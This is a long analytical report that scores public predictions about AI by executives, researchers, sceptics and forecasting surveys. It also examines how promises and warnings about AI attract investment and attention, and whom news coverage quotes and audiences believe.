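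Nobody has measured the share of code that AI generates across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by the software firm Sonar, in which programmers who already used AI estimated that it had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The article warns against averaging the two figures because they cover different people and different code. Figures for public projects are much lower. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) examined 5,682 code repositories behind widely used software and found declared AI involvement in 4.13% of changes in the first half of 2026. Amplifying (2026) found visible signs of an AI agent in 17.8% of 1,990 recent proposals to change public code on GitHub. Both are minimum figures, since programmers need not disclose that they used AI.

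If Amodei was talking about his own company, he came much closer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's code in the low single digits before February 2025 and at more than 80% in May 2026. In January 2026, a spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic as a whole had therefore probably not reached 90% even four months after the deadline, but extrapolating from the early 2025 figure would have produced a much less accurate forecast. In October 2025, Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic, then narrowed this to many of its teams. The technology blog Daring Fireball, which had saved the quotation for a year expecting to mock it, concluded in March 2026 that 90% of newly written lines might well be AI-generated.

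AI's share of lines of code is also a poor measure of how much work it does. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it, including tests and small tools they would otherwise have skipped, so AI's share can rise a lot without replacing much human effort. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. EconoTimes describes a trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. METR's follow-up in February 2026 found tentative signs that newer tools speed people up.

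Amodei's forecast about jobs is harder to score because he has given several versions of it, which Lichtenberg traces. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI takes over 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. One of these statements will fit whichever way unemployment moves, so the fair test is the May 2025 version, which has numbers and a deadline. Unemployment would have to more than double from the 4.2% of June 2026 by May 2030 for that version to come true. A forecast by McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, can be checked sooner. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year's time, at least not because of AI.

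Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI in 2025 that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He was roughly right about what AI could do. By the end of 2025 the best model fixed about 81% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software faults, although many of Anthropic's staff still thought Claude's code was worse than their own. Axios cited his remark as a prediction that mid-level coders would soon be unnecessary, perhaps that same year. That prediction was wrong, but on jobs Zuckerberg had said only that the need for human coders would eventually fall.

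### Deadlines that passed

Musk has repeatedly predicted that a technology was about a year away. At a Tesla event for investors in April 2019, he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Tesla did not start selling robotaxi rides until June 2025, in one city, with a small fleet and an employee in each car. He has also given at least two dates for AGI. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if it had not arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a wager in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In April 2024 he brought the date forward, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. An investor then offered to raise the stake against him to $10 million, according to Marcus in *$10 million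 says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, but Musk took neither bet.

Musk's deadline for AI "smarter than any one human" passed with AI ahead of nearly everyone at some tasks and behind most people at others. At the end of 2025 the best model solved about 41% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics questions, while the best score on a test of simple computer tasks was 73%. "Smarter than any one human" normally means more than doing well at the first kind of task, though someone could defend Musk by counting only that kind.

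Altman's forecast of superintelligence is too vague to be proved wrong in the same way. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is mid-2038. He did not define superintelligence precisely enough for anyone to judge whether it had arrived, and he said only that it was possible. In January 2025 he wrote that AI agents "may" that year "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. The computer scientist Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, reports that this did not happen outside programming, which was a large exception. For example, OpenAI's agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a property website.

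Hinton was a leading researcher when he made his forecast, years before he left Google. He told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was an expert on neural networks but knew less about the rest of a radiologist's job, such as advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

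### The sceptics' record

LeCun's mistake was also about neural networks, his own subject. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within the year, ChatGPT could correctly answer a question about this. LeCun could reply that a correct answer is not the same as understanding the physical world, but he had predicted that the model would never learn the fact. In January 2025 he made a broader forecast, that by 2030 nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system.

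Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by how confident he was, and reviewed them a year later, which few founders do. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" means 90%, his Brier score on them is about 0.06, which is excellent.

Most of the predictions were easy, however. Marcus's list in *Review of past predictions* includes forecasts that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI models would still make things up, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. One way to test such forecasts is to ask whether anyone serious was predicting the opposite. Some of Marcus's forecasts pass, since Musk was forecasting superhuman AI by the end of the year and technology executives were promising a workforce of agents, but many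 do not. A forecast that models will still make mistakes is also consistent with any amount of progress short of perfection.

Marcus's riskier predictions did worse. He thought, with medium confidence, that 2025 could well be the year when major AI companies' valuations started to fall. By June 2026 Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). He had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in an earlier forecast. For 2026 he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so no event in 2026 could prove him wrong.

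His larger argument, which goes back to 2022, is that making language models bigger would bring diminishing returns. Companies have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them, so both sides can say the results support them. If he meant that progress would slow down, the evidence is against him. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks models can reliably finish used to double every seven months and has lately doubled about every four. In March 2024 its own models could finish tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later they could finish tasks that take twelve hours.

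### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys of many forecasters avoid some of the arguments about famous quotations. In 2016 researchers asked several hundred AI specialists when machines would be able to do particular tasks. The typical respondent gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, driving a lorry by 2027 and working as a surgeon by 2053. ChatGPT could write such an essay before the end of 2022, but the forecasts were not all too slow, and some of the dates have yet to come.

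In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues criticised, respondents gave an even chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. The 13-year shift suggests that ChatGPT had surprised many respondents and that their answers were not very stable. The wording of the question made a bigger difference. When respondents in 2023 were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, so a politician could quote either 2047 or 2116 as the view of the experts.

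In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Entrants estimated how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The specialists' average estimate was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, the specialists' average scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Good general forecasters rely on how often similar things have happened before, which misled them here. The institute's newer panel doubts the short timelines of AI company leaders. It may be right, but the earlier forecasters' error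 makes its scepticism weaker evidence.

Enthusiasts have not always been too optimistic either. At the end of 2024 the project AI Digest asked volunteers to forecast a set of measures for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Most were fairly junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

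| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, or 24% with a model just announced | 40% | 41% |
| Real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, or 72% with a model just announced | 88% | 81% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
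| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics, too high on software faults and too low on cybersecurity. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, perhaps partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a better figure would still have left them well short. They expected public concern to grow far more than it did.

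The volunteers also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge anybody by.

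AI kept advancing quickly in mathematics after those forecasts closed. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an August 2026 post by the AI blogger thezvi, described results that settled several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Those failures don't make the ten solutions any less real, but a forecaster would need to know how many there were to estimate the chance that the next problem will be solved.

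### Why famous predictions cannot rank the groups

Founders have more misses than sceptics in the table of ten predictions, but that means very little, because another writer could pick ten others and get a different ranking. People remember a prediction because it failed badly, because it came true against the odds or because the speaker keeps bringing it up. Many still mention Hinton's remark about radiologists after ten years, but hardly anyone mentions what specialists predicted about high-school essays in 2016. Journalists also prefer bold claims to careful ones, and bold claims help founders raise money.

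Speakers are also selective about the successes they cite. Amodei told the Council that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened, and his group did bet their careers on the idea, but listeners do not hear what else they expected. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress over the past three years had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which is a wide margin for a three-year period.

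People who mark their own predictions tend to be lenient. The State of AI Report, which investors and researchers publish each year, deserves credit for publishing verdicts on its past forecasts. It had predicted that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump's order instead put pressure on the states through lawsuits and funding, and the Supreme Court did not strike it down. The report marked the forecast "partial", but a stricter judge would have marked it wrong because the forecast required both events.

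A fair comparison would put the same questions to founders, academics and sceptics in advance, ask each for probabilities, and have someone else judge the outcomes. The AI Digest exercise came close to this for two groups of enthusiasts. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later did about equally well on the 2025 questions, and the later group's slight lead could easily be chance. Whether someone believed in imminent superintelligence therefore indicated almost nothing about how accurate their year-ahead forecasts would be. Chief executives rarely enter such exercises, so there is no equivalent evidence about them.

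On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage, who expects fast progress, bet that it would. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses he gives $20,000. Someone who accepted Brundage's odds for the money should believe that the chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%, so the bet shows his confidence much more precisely than an interview would. It shows less about Marcus, who only had to think Brundage's chance was lower than that.

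Even these two had to amend their terms after a mathematician objected to the task of turning published proofs into a form that computers can check. They settled on a test of 20 papers, with success required on all 20. A panel of judges will decide the outcome and may take months to do so.

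## How promises and warnings about AI win money and attention

People have to decide whether to act on a prediction about AI long before anyone can check it. Sam Altman's "few thousand days" until superintelligence will not be over for years, but investors, rival companies and governments responded to forecasts like his within months. Decades before ChatGPT, sociologists were studying how forecasts change behaviour in fields such as television, industrial filters and nanotechnology.

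### How a promise becomes an obligation

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) claimed that promises about a technology turn into requirements. He studied a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations of the project shaped its research agenda and protected it.

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, define expectations as present-day representations of future technological situations and capabilities. People use them to attract interest and investment and to decide who should do what. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, study how people use claims about the future to gather resources in the present, rather than whether those claims come true. They think such claims matter most before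 a technology reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful.

Researchers usually start with a vague promise about a technology. Funders who like it pay for a project, which gives the researchers some protection while they have little to show. In return, the funders want something more specific, so the promise becomes a list of things the researchers have to deliver. Borup and Konrad (2004) describe several rounds of this in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, with new promises leading to new requirements. The gap between the promise and the technology doesn't always shrink over the rounds.

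Companies and countries that have not joined also feel obliged to once enough others have, because staying out looks like falling behind. In the 1980s European governments backed their own high-definition television system because they feared Japan's, and gave it up in the early 1990s as digital broadcasting overtook it.

A rival who doubts the promise may still join in, because staying out could lose it more money. Suppose a company would have to spend $50 billion to compete in AI, and would lose $500 billion of business if it stayed out and AI succeeded. Competing is worth the cost if the chance of success is above 10%, so a company that puts the chance at 15% will spend the money on something it thinks will probably fail. Heavy spending by large companies is therefore weak evidence that their leaders believe the forecasts.

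OpenAI's fundraising followed these steps fairly closely. In *The Intelligence Age*, his essay of September 2024, Altman promised shared prosperity "to an unimaginable degree". He also warned that unless people built enough computing infrastructure, AI would be a scarce resource that countries fought wars over and mostly the rich could use. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a study of what AI executives write, reports that investors put more than $100 billion into AI companies that year. On 21 January 2025, four months after the essay, OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that they intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The Trump administration backed the plan and in the same week ordered officials to remove "barriers to American leadership" in AI.

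Rivals had accepted the obligation to invest even earlier. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, the same reasoning as the arithmetic above. Elon Musk attacked OpenAI's plan by saying that its backers didn't have the money. He did not question the goal, and his own company, xAI, was building a giant data centre.

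Investors also had reasons to buy shares that did not depend on promises. ChatGPT had been on sale since early 2023, and sales by the leading AI companies were growing faster than forecasters expected. The theory also does not separate good promises from bad ones, because it predicts the same behaviour in both cases, but it does suggest that the distinction is less clear than it looks. As *The Compulsory Imaginary* points out, a promise attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. A founder's claim can go beyond the evidence at the time, and so count as hype, and then come true partly because people believed it.

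Promises about new technology often don't come true, or come true late. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who study such promises, observes in *About the network* that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. Borup and Konrad describe cycles in which expectations grow, collapse and sometimes grow again in a changed form. Driverless cars went through such a cycle. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, promised them to everyone within five years. Investors spent more than $100 billion, but the cars were still in prototype phases by 2024, as Marcus (2024) complained in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate*. By the time General Motors withdrew support from Cruise, its driverless-car division, Cruise had more people in a remote operations centre than cars on the road. Paid robotaxi rides have since spread to a number of cities,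 but later and on a smaller scale than Brin promised.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has gone further than any other member of the AI elite in turning the promise of AI into an obligation to develop it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he described a future in which every child has a patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he wrote that more technology could solve any material problem, that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". His list of enemies included the precautionary principle, which holds that people should hold back a risky technology until they know it is safe.

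Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and a patient's death while waiting for a drug is as serious as a death from an unsafe one. But calling delay murder assumes that faster AI would save more people than it harmed, which the two sides dispute. Marcus compared Andreessen's list of enemies to Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of communism in the 1950s. He thinks people who want AI to go as fast as possible are really trying to shield investors from responsibility. Andreessen does have a stake in AI, but that doesn't refute his point about delay.

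### What seven executives wrote

Pérez-Urbina wanted to know how common Andreessen's outlook is among people who control the funding and development of AI. He coined the term *Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* for excessive trust in technology to solve complicated social problems, and looked for it in what these people had published.

In March 2025, he used set criteria to choose 19 people. They included the chief executives and chief technology officers of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). He added the managing partners of venture capital firms that were among the ten largest and had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He also included Musk and Mark Zuckerberg for their prominence.

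Next he searched for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and found 32. He kept the authors who had written the most, measured by total words and number of publication dates, and took two texts from each. The final 14 texts, dated from 2017 to 2025, were by Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Demis Hassabis had published nothing that qualified, because they mostly speak in interviews, podcasts and short posts.

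Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. Twelve of his codes mark signs of the doctrine, such as presenting technology as the engine of progress, putting efficiency first or predicting a near-utopia, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more codes record how the author handles a worry about AI, for example by admitting a risk, proposing a technical remedy, proposing a non-technical one or dismissing the worry. Each code counts once or twice depending on how central or forceful he judged it to be. He adds up the weighted counts per 1,000 words on each side, giving a total *P* for the doctrine and a total *A* against it, and calculates two scores:

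$$\text{adherence} = P - A \qquad\qquad \text{balance} = \frac{\min(P, A)}{P + A}$$

His own example is a 2,000-word text. Six sentences present technology as the engine of progress, which is three per 1,000 words, and this code counts double, giving 6. Four sentences put efficiency first, which is two per 1,000 words, and this code counts once, giving 2. If the author's replies to worries add another 2, *P* is 10. If sentences against the doctrine add up to 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 / 15 = 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a wholly one-sided text to 0.5 for a text with equal sides. This imaginary author favours the doctrine but gives the other side a fair amount of space.

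The real texts differed widely, but the typical one leaned moderately towards the doctrine. Both of Andreessen's were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's remarks on safety at a British summit in November 2023 were almost as one-sided in the opposite direction. Amodei's later essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is what Pérez-Urbina calls *benign techno-optimism*, in which the author hopes for a great deal from AI but says that laws and institutions have to steer it. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged some risk and then went on to manage it, justify it or resolve it in technology's favour. Andreessen acknowledged no concerns in his manifesto, the only exception.

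Proposing a technical remedy adds two points to a text's score for the doctrine, and rebutting a criticism adds one, whether or not the rebuttal is correct. An executive who proposed a reliable test for dangerous models would therefore score as more devoted to technology than one who proposed nothing. Pérez-Urbina offers the scores as a guide for closer reading and warns against treating them as measures of what people believe.

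He also found that the writing became more polarised after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Ten of the 14 texts date from after the launch, including the four most in favour of the doctrine and the two most against it. If those six had been spread at random, all of them would have fallen among the later ten about 7% of the time, so the pattern is only suggestive. He adds that four of the five texts that most often dismissed worries were also from the later period, but three or four would be expected there by chance.

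Comparing each author's own texts from before and after the launch is more informative, but only Khosla and Pichai have one from each period. Both moved from a roughly neutral position to a strongly favourable one. In 2020 Pichai wrote that good regulation would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability. In 2025 he wrote that successful policy deals with risks "without stymying innovation". Pérez-Urbina attributes such shifts to technical breakthroughs, commercial rivalry, competition with China and a reaction against the safety debate of early 2023. He adds that an author may also have been writing for a different audience.

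He did not measure how readers interpreted the executives' writing. He states that the study cannot show that this writing changed public opinion or policy, and recommends surveys and experiments to find out.

### Whether warnings are also advertising

Promises about AI have an obvious commercial use, and many critics argue that warnings do too. They point to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures.

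Marcus thinks that talk of imminent doom makes AI sound cleverer than it is, raises share prices and distracts from harms that companies are already causing, such as misinformation. He notes that none of the technology leaders who signed the statement appears to have slowed down. Others suspect the warnings are a plan to burden competitors. Andreessen borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported because they thought drink was wicked and bootleggers supported because they made money selling it illegally. In his version, the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit if the government licensed a few approved companies and kept everyone else out.

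Warnings can also raise money, much as Van Lente described for promises. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By the end of 2015 the two men had launched OpenAI with pledges of $1 billion. Anthropic similarly justifies its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies focused on safety at the front. This reasoning turns the danger into a requirement that responsible people build the technology, for which they need funds.

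Some warnings are much older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that could design better machines might leave human intelligence far behind, and he added the condition that it be docile enough to stay under control. In a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he was founding the company within months, so the post is weaker evidence than its date suggests.

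Scientists without AI companies to sell provide better evidence. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio that year put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, cites such statements alongside Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes wrong on the scale of human civilisation. It also cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues criticised, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

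The paper overstates this by calling it a broad consensus that the threat is significant, since 62% gave a lower figure. Researchers can also have reasons to exaggerate. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) blames the research community itself for much AI hype, including unfounded claims that general intelligence is close. Even so, marketing cannot explain the fear among the many people who have nothing to sell.

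Several heads of technology companies have played down the dangers of AI, which suggests that warnings of doom do not sell products. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has earned more from the AI boom than almost any other, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone his warnings down, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Zuckerberg evidently believed that warnings were bad for business. Altman also sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and he did not mention extinction in *The Intelligence Age*. He may have used fear to attract talent and dropped it when regulation became a threat, or he may have become less afraid.

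*Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. Critics could call that marketing, though these developers also know the most about the risks. Companies most often named discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud, none of which is good advertising. Companies rarely mentioned AI with goals that conflict with people's, the subject of most extinction warnings.

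In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that warnings about AI raised money. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. They argue that the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They add that a warning need not promote the product, since AI might help people make biological weapons without being all-powerful. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The point about ChatGPT does not depend on who makes it, but it shows only that a causal link between warnings and funding is unproven. A researcher could test for one by comparing AI companies' share prices or funding terms just before and after prominent warnings.

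Critics of AI companies face a similar accusation. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He complained that critics accept a company's claims about how powerful its product is and only change the verdict from good to bad. An activist who warns that chatbots will soon replace every office worker, for example, is repeating a sales claim. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea and argues that hopes and fears about AGI together keep the hype going.

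Some critics make the opposite charge, that alarm damages the industry. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) call the fear of AI a *technopanic*, a public alarm about a new technology far out of proportion to its dangers. In their view, advocacy groups with rich philanthropic backers supply extreme forecasts, journalists amplify them, and lawmakers respond with rules that keep useful products from people. Andreessen likewise called the reaction to AI a moral panic. Past alarms over comic books and video games look foolish now, but those over asbestos and leaded petrol do not, so history alone cannot show whether the fear of AI is excessive. Thierer and Barkley work for think tanks that favour light regulation, and Andreessen invests in the companies that would be regulated.

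Vinsel and the technopanic writers agree that frightening claims go beyond the evidence, but disagree about who benefits. Each could be right about a different audience, because the same warning might encourage an investor and alarm a senator. Neither label shows that a given warning is false.

### Sincerity and strategy

People's statements are better evidence of sincerity if they made them before they had a stake or after they gave it up, so what Hinton said after leaving Google is stronger evidence than a chief executive's signature. Private messages are even better evidence. Altman's email to Musk suggests that his concern about AI was real, since he had no public to impress, and that he also wanted to beat Google.

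Actions against its own interests are also evidence of whether a company believes its warnings, but they are harder to interpret than Marcus implies. A company that warns of catastrophe and keeps building may be insincere, or it may believe that stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody less careful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes this collective action problem. One way to tell which is true is to check whether the company supports rules that would bind every competitor, including itself, and whether its lobbyists work for the same rules in private. Pérez-Urbina recommends comparing companies' lobbying with their public statements in this way.

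A financial disclosure can be true and still mislead if it is incomplete. Altman told the Senate that he had no shares in OpenAI. Marcus, who had testified beside him, later pointed out that Altman owned stock in the start-up investor Y Combinator, which owned stock in OpenAI. Marcus said the indirect stake was probably worth tens of millions of dollars.

A speaker who passes all of these tests can still be wrong, and sincere founders are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true chance of AI transforming the economy within ten years is 50%, and a hundred people considering starting an AI company have honest estimates spread evenly between 20% and 80%. If only those above 70% go ahead, the public will hear from founders whose average estimate is 75%, even though none of them is lying. Investors add to the effect when they prefer to back the most confident founders. The same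 selection affects people who warn about AI, because those who give up other careers to campaign against a catastrophe are mostly those who think it most likely.

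## Whom the news quotes and whom the public believes

People usually learn of a founder's forecast from a news story or from someone who read one, so its effect depends on whom reporters quote and whom audiences believe. Researchers have counted quotations and tested messages about AI on thousands of volunteers, but hardly any of those tests used an executive's name.

### Whom reporters quote

Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study from the Reuters Institute in Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets and found that people from industry were the largest group of sources. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles centred on companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

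Some of the academics had ties to industry too. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published by the Reuters Institute in 2019, searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets, going back to 1980, for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in each country. The 16% of academics with ties to companies received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the scholarly citations. Per head, they received about nine times as many mentions as the other academics. A statistical model that allowed for differences such as citations and length of career put the ratio at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, with a large margin of uncertainty. The study found no significant link between how often scholars cited an academic and how often the news mentioned them.

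Company publicity departments may explain part of the gap, but the gap could also arise because technology companies hire academics who are already famous. The study covers only very highly cited people, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the field.

Reporters' habits also concentrate attention on a few people. Ten people in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the academics received none. One British journalist said that reporters who find a source with "a plausible manner" tend to use that person for too long. Others admitted to reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles. A reader who sees the same researcher in five newspapers may therefore be reading one interview five times, and the four repeats add no more evidence than the guru's followers do in Goldman's example.

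In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The remaining 33% came from all other sectors, including government, universities and civil society. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

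These figures show who gets quoted but not whether reporters favour the industry. A reporter who covers a product launch or a lawsuit between two technology companies has to quote the companies, and early 2024 had plenty of both. Nobody can say whether 67% is high without a similar count for another industry, such as drugs or cars. The 67% also includes engineers and heads of small start-ups, most of whom do not belong to the AI elite. The count gives equal weight to quotations that an article endorses and those it refutes.

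Coverage that relies heavily on company sources can still be gloomy, particularly when the companies themselves are issuing warnings. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations of AI and a focus on economics, and a Canadian study that found few critical voices. Most of that research predates ChatGPT. More recently, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared news stories across the world and found that North American coverage of AI stressed cautionary lessons more than coverage elsewhere did. Much of the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the generally negative tone of North American news.

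The newspaper counts stop in early 2024 and leave out the places where executives speak longest. Zuckerberg made his forecast about AI engineers on Joe Rogan's podcast, Amodei reviewed his own record on Dwarkesh Patel's, and Musk posts on X, which he owns. On a podcast, an executive may talk for two hours with no competing source, so a researcher would have to count minutes and listeners instead of quotations. News outlets then quote the most striking sentence, as Axios did with Zuckerberg's.

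### What changes people's minds

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that varied both a message about AI and its messenger. The researchers randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. One group read nothing. The other four read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet, about either how AI can save energy or how much energy it uses. Everyone then gave several ratings between −100 and 100.

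The texts had a large effect on beliefs about AI's impact on the environment. People who had read nothing rated that impact 8.5 on average, or slightly favourable. Good news raised the rating by 20.5 points and bad news lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies moved much less. It averaged 41.7 among people who had read nothing. Bad news raised it by 5.4 points and good news lowered it by 4.2, though the fall could be chance. The texts changed beliefs roughly five times as much as they changed support for regulation. That fits the earlier survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in which people who expected AI to be useful held no particular view on how to govern it.

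Who delivered the news made almost no difference to beliefs. Good news raised them by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the messenger had minimal impact in general, but their evidence on regulation is weaker. Bad news raised support for rules by 7.6 points when a scientist delivered it and by about 3 points when a news outlet did. With about 430 people in a group, the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 6 points either way, so a messenger effect as large as the effect of the message could have gone undetected.

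The result also does not apply to executives. Both versions relied on scientists' authority, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, and neither messenger had a product to sell. Good news about AI in buildings and heating also made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although a chatbot has little to do with heating. This helps explain why executives make promises.

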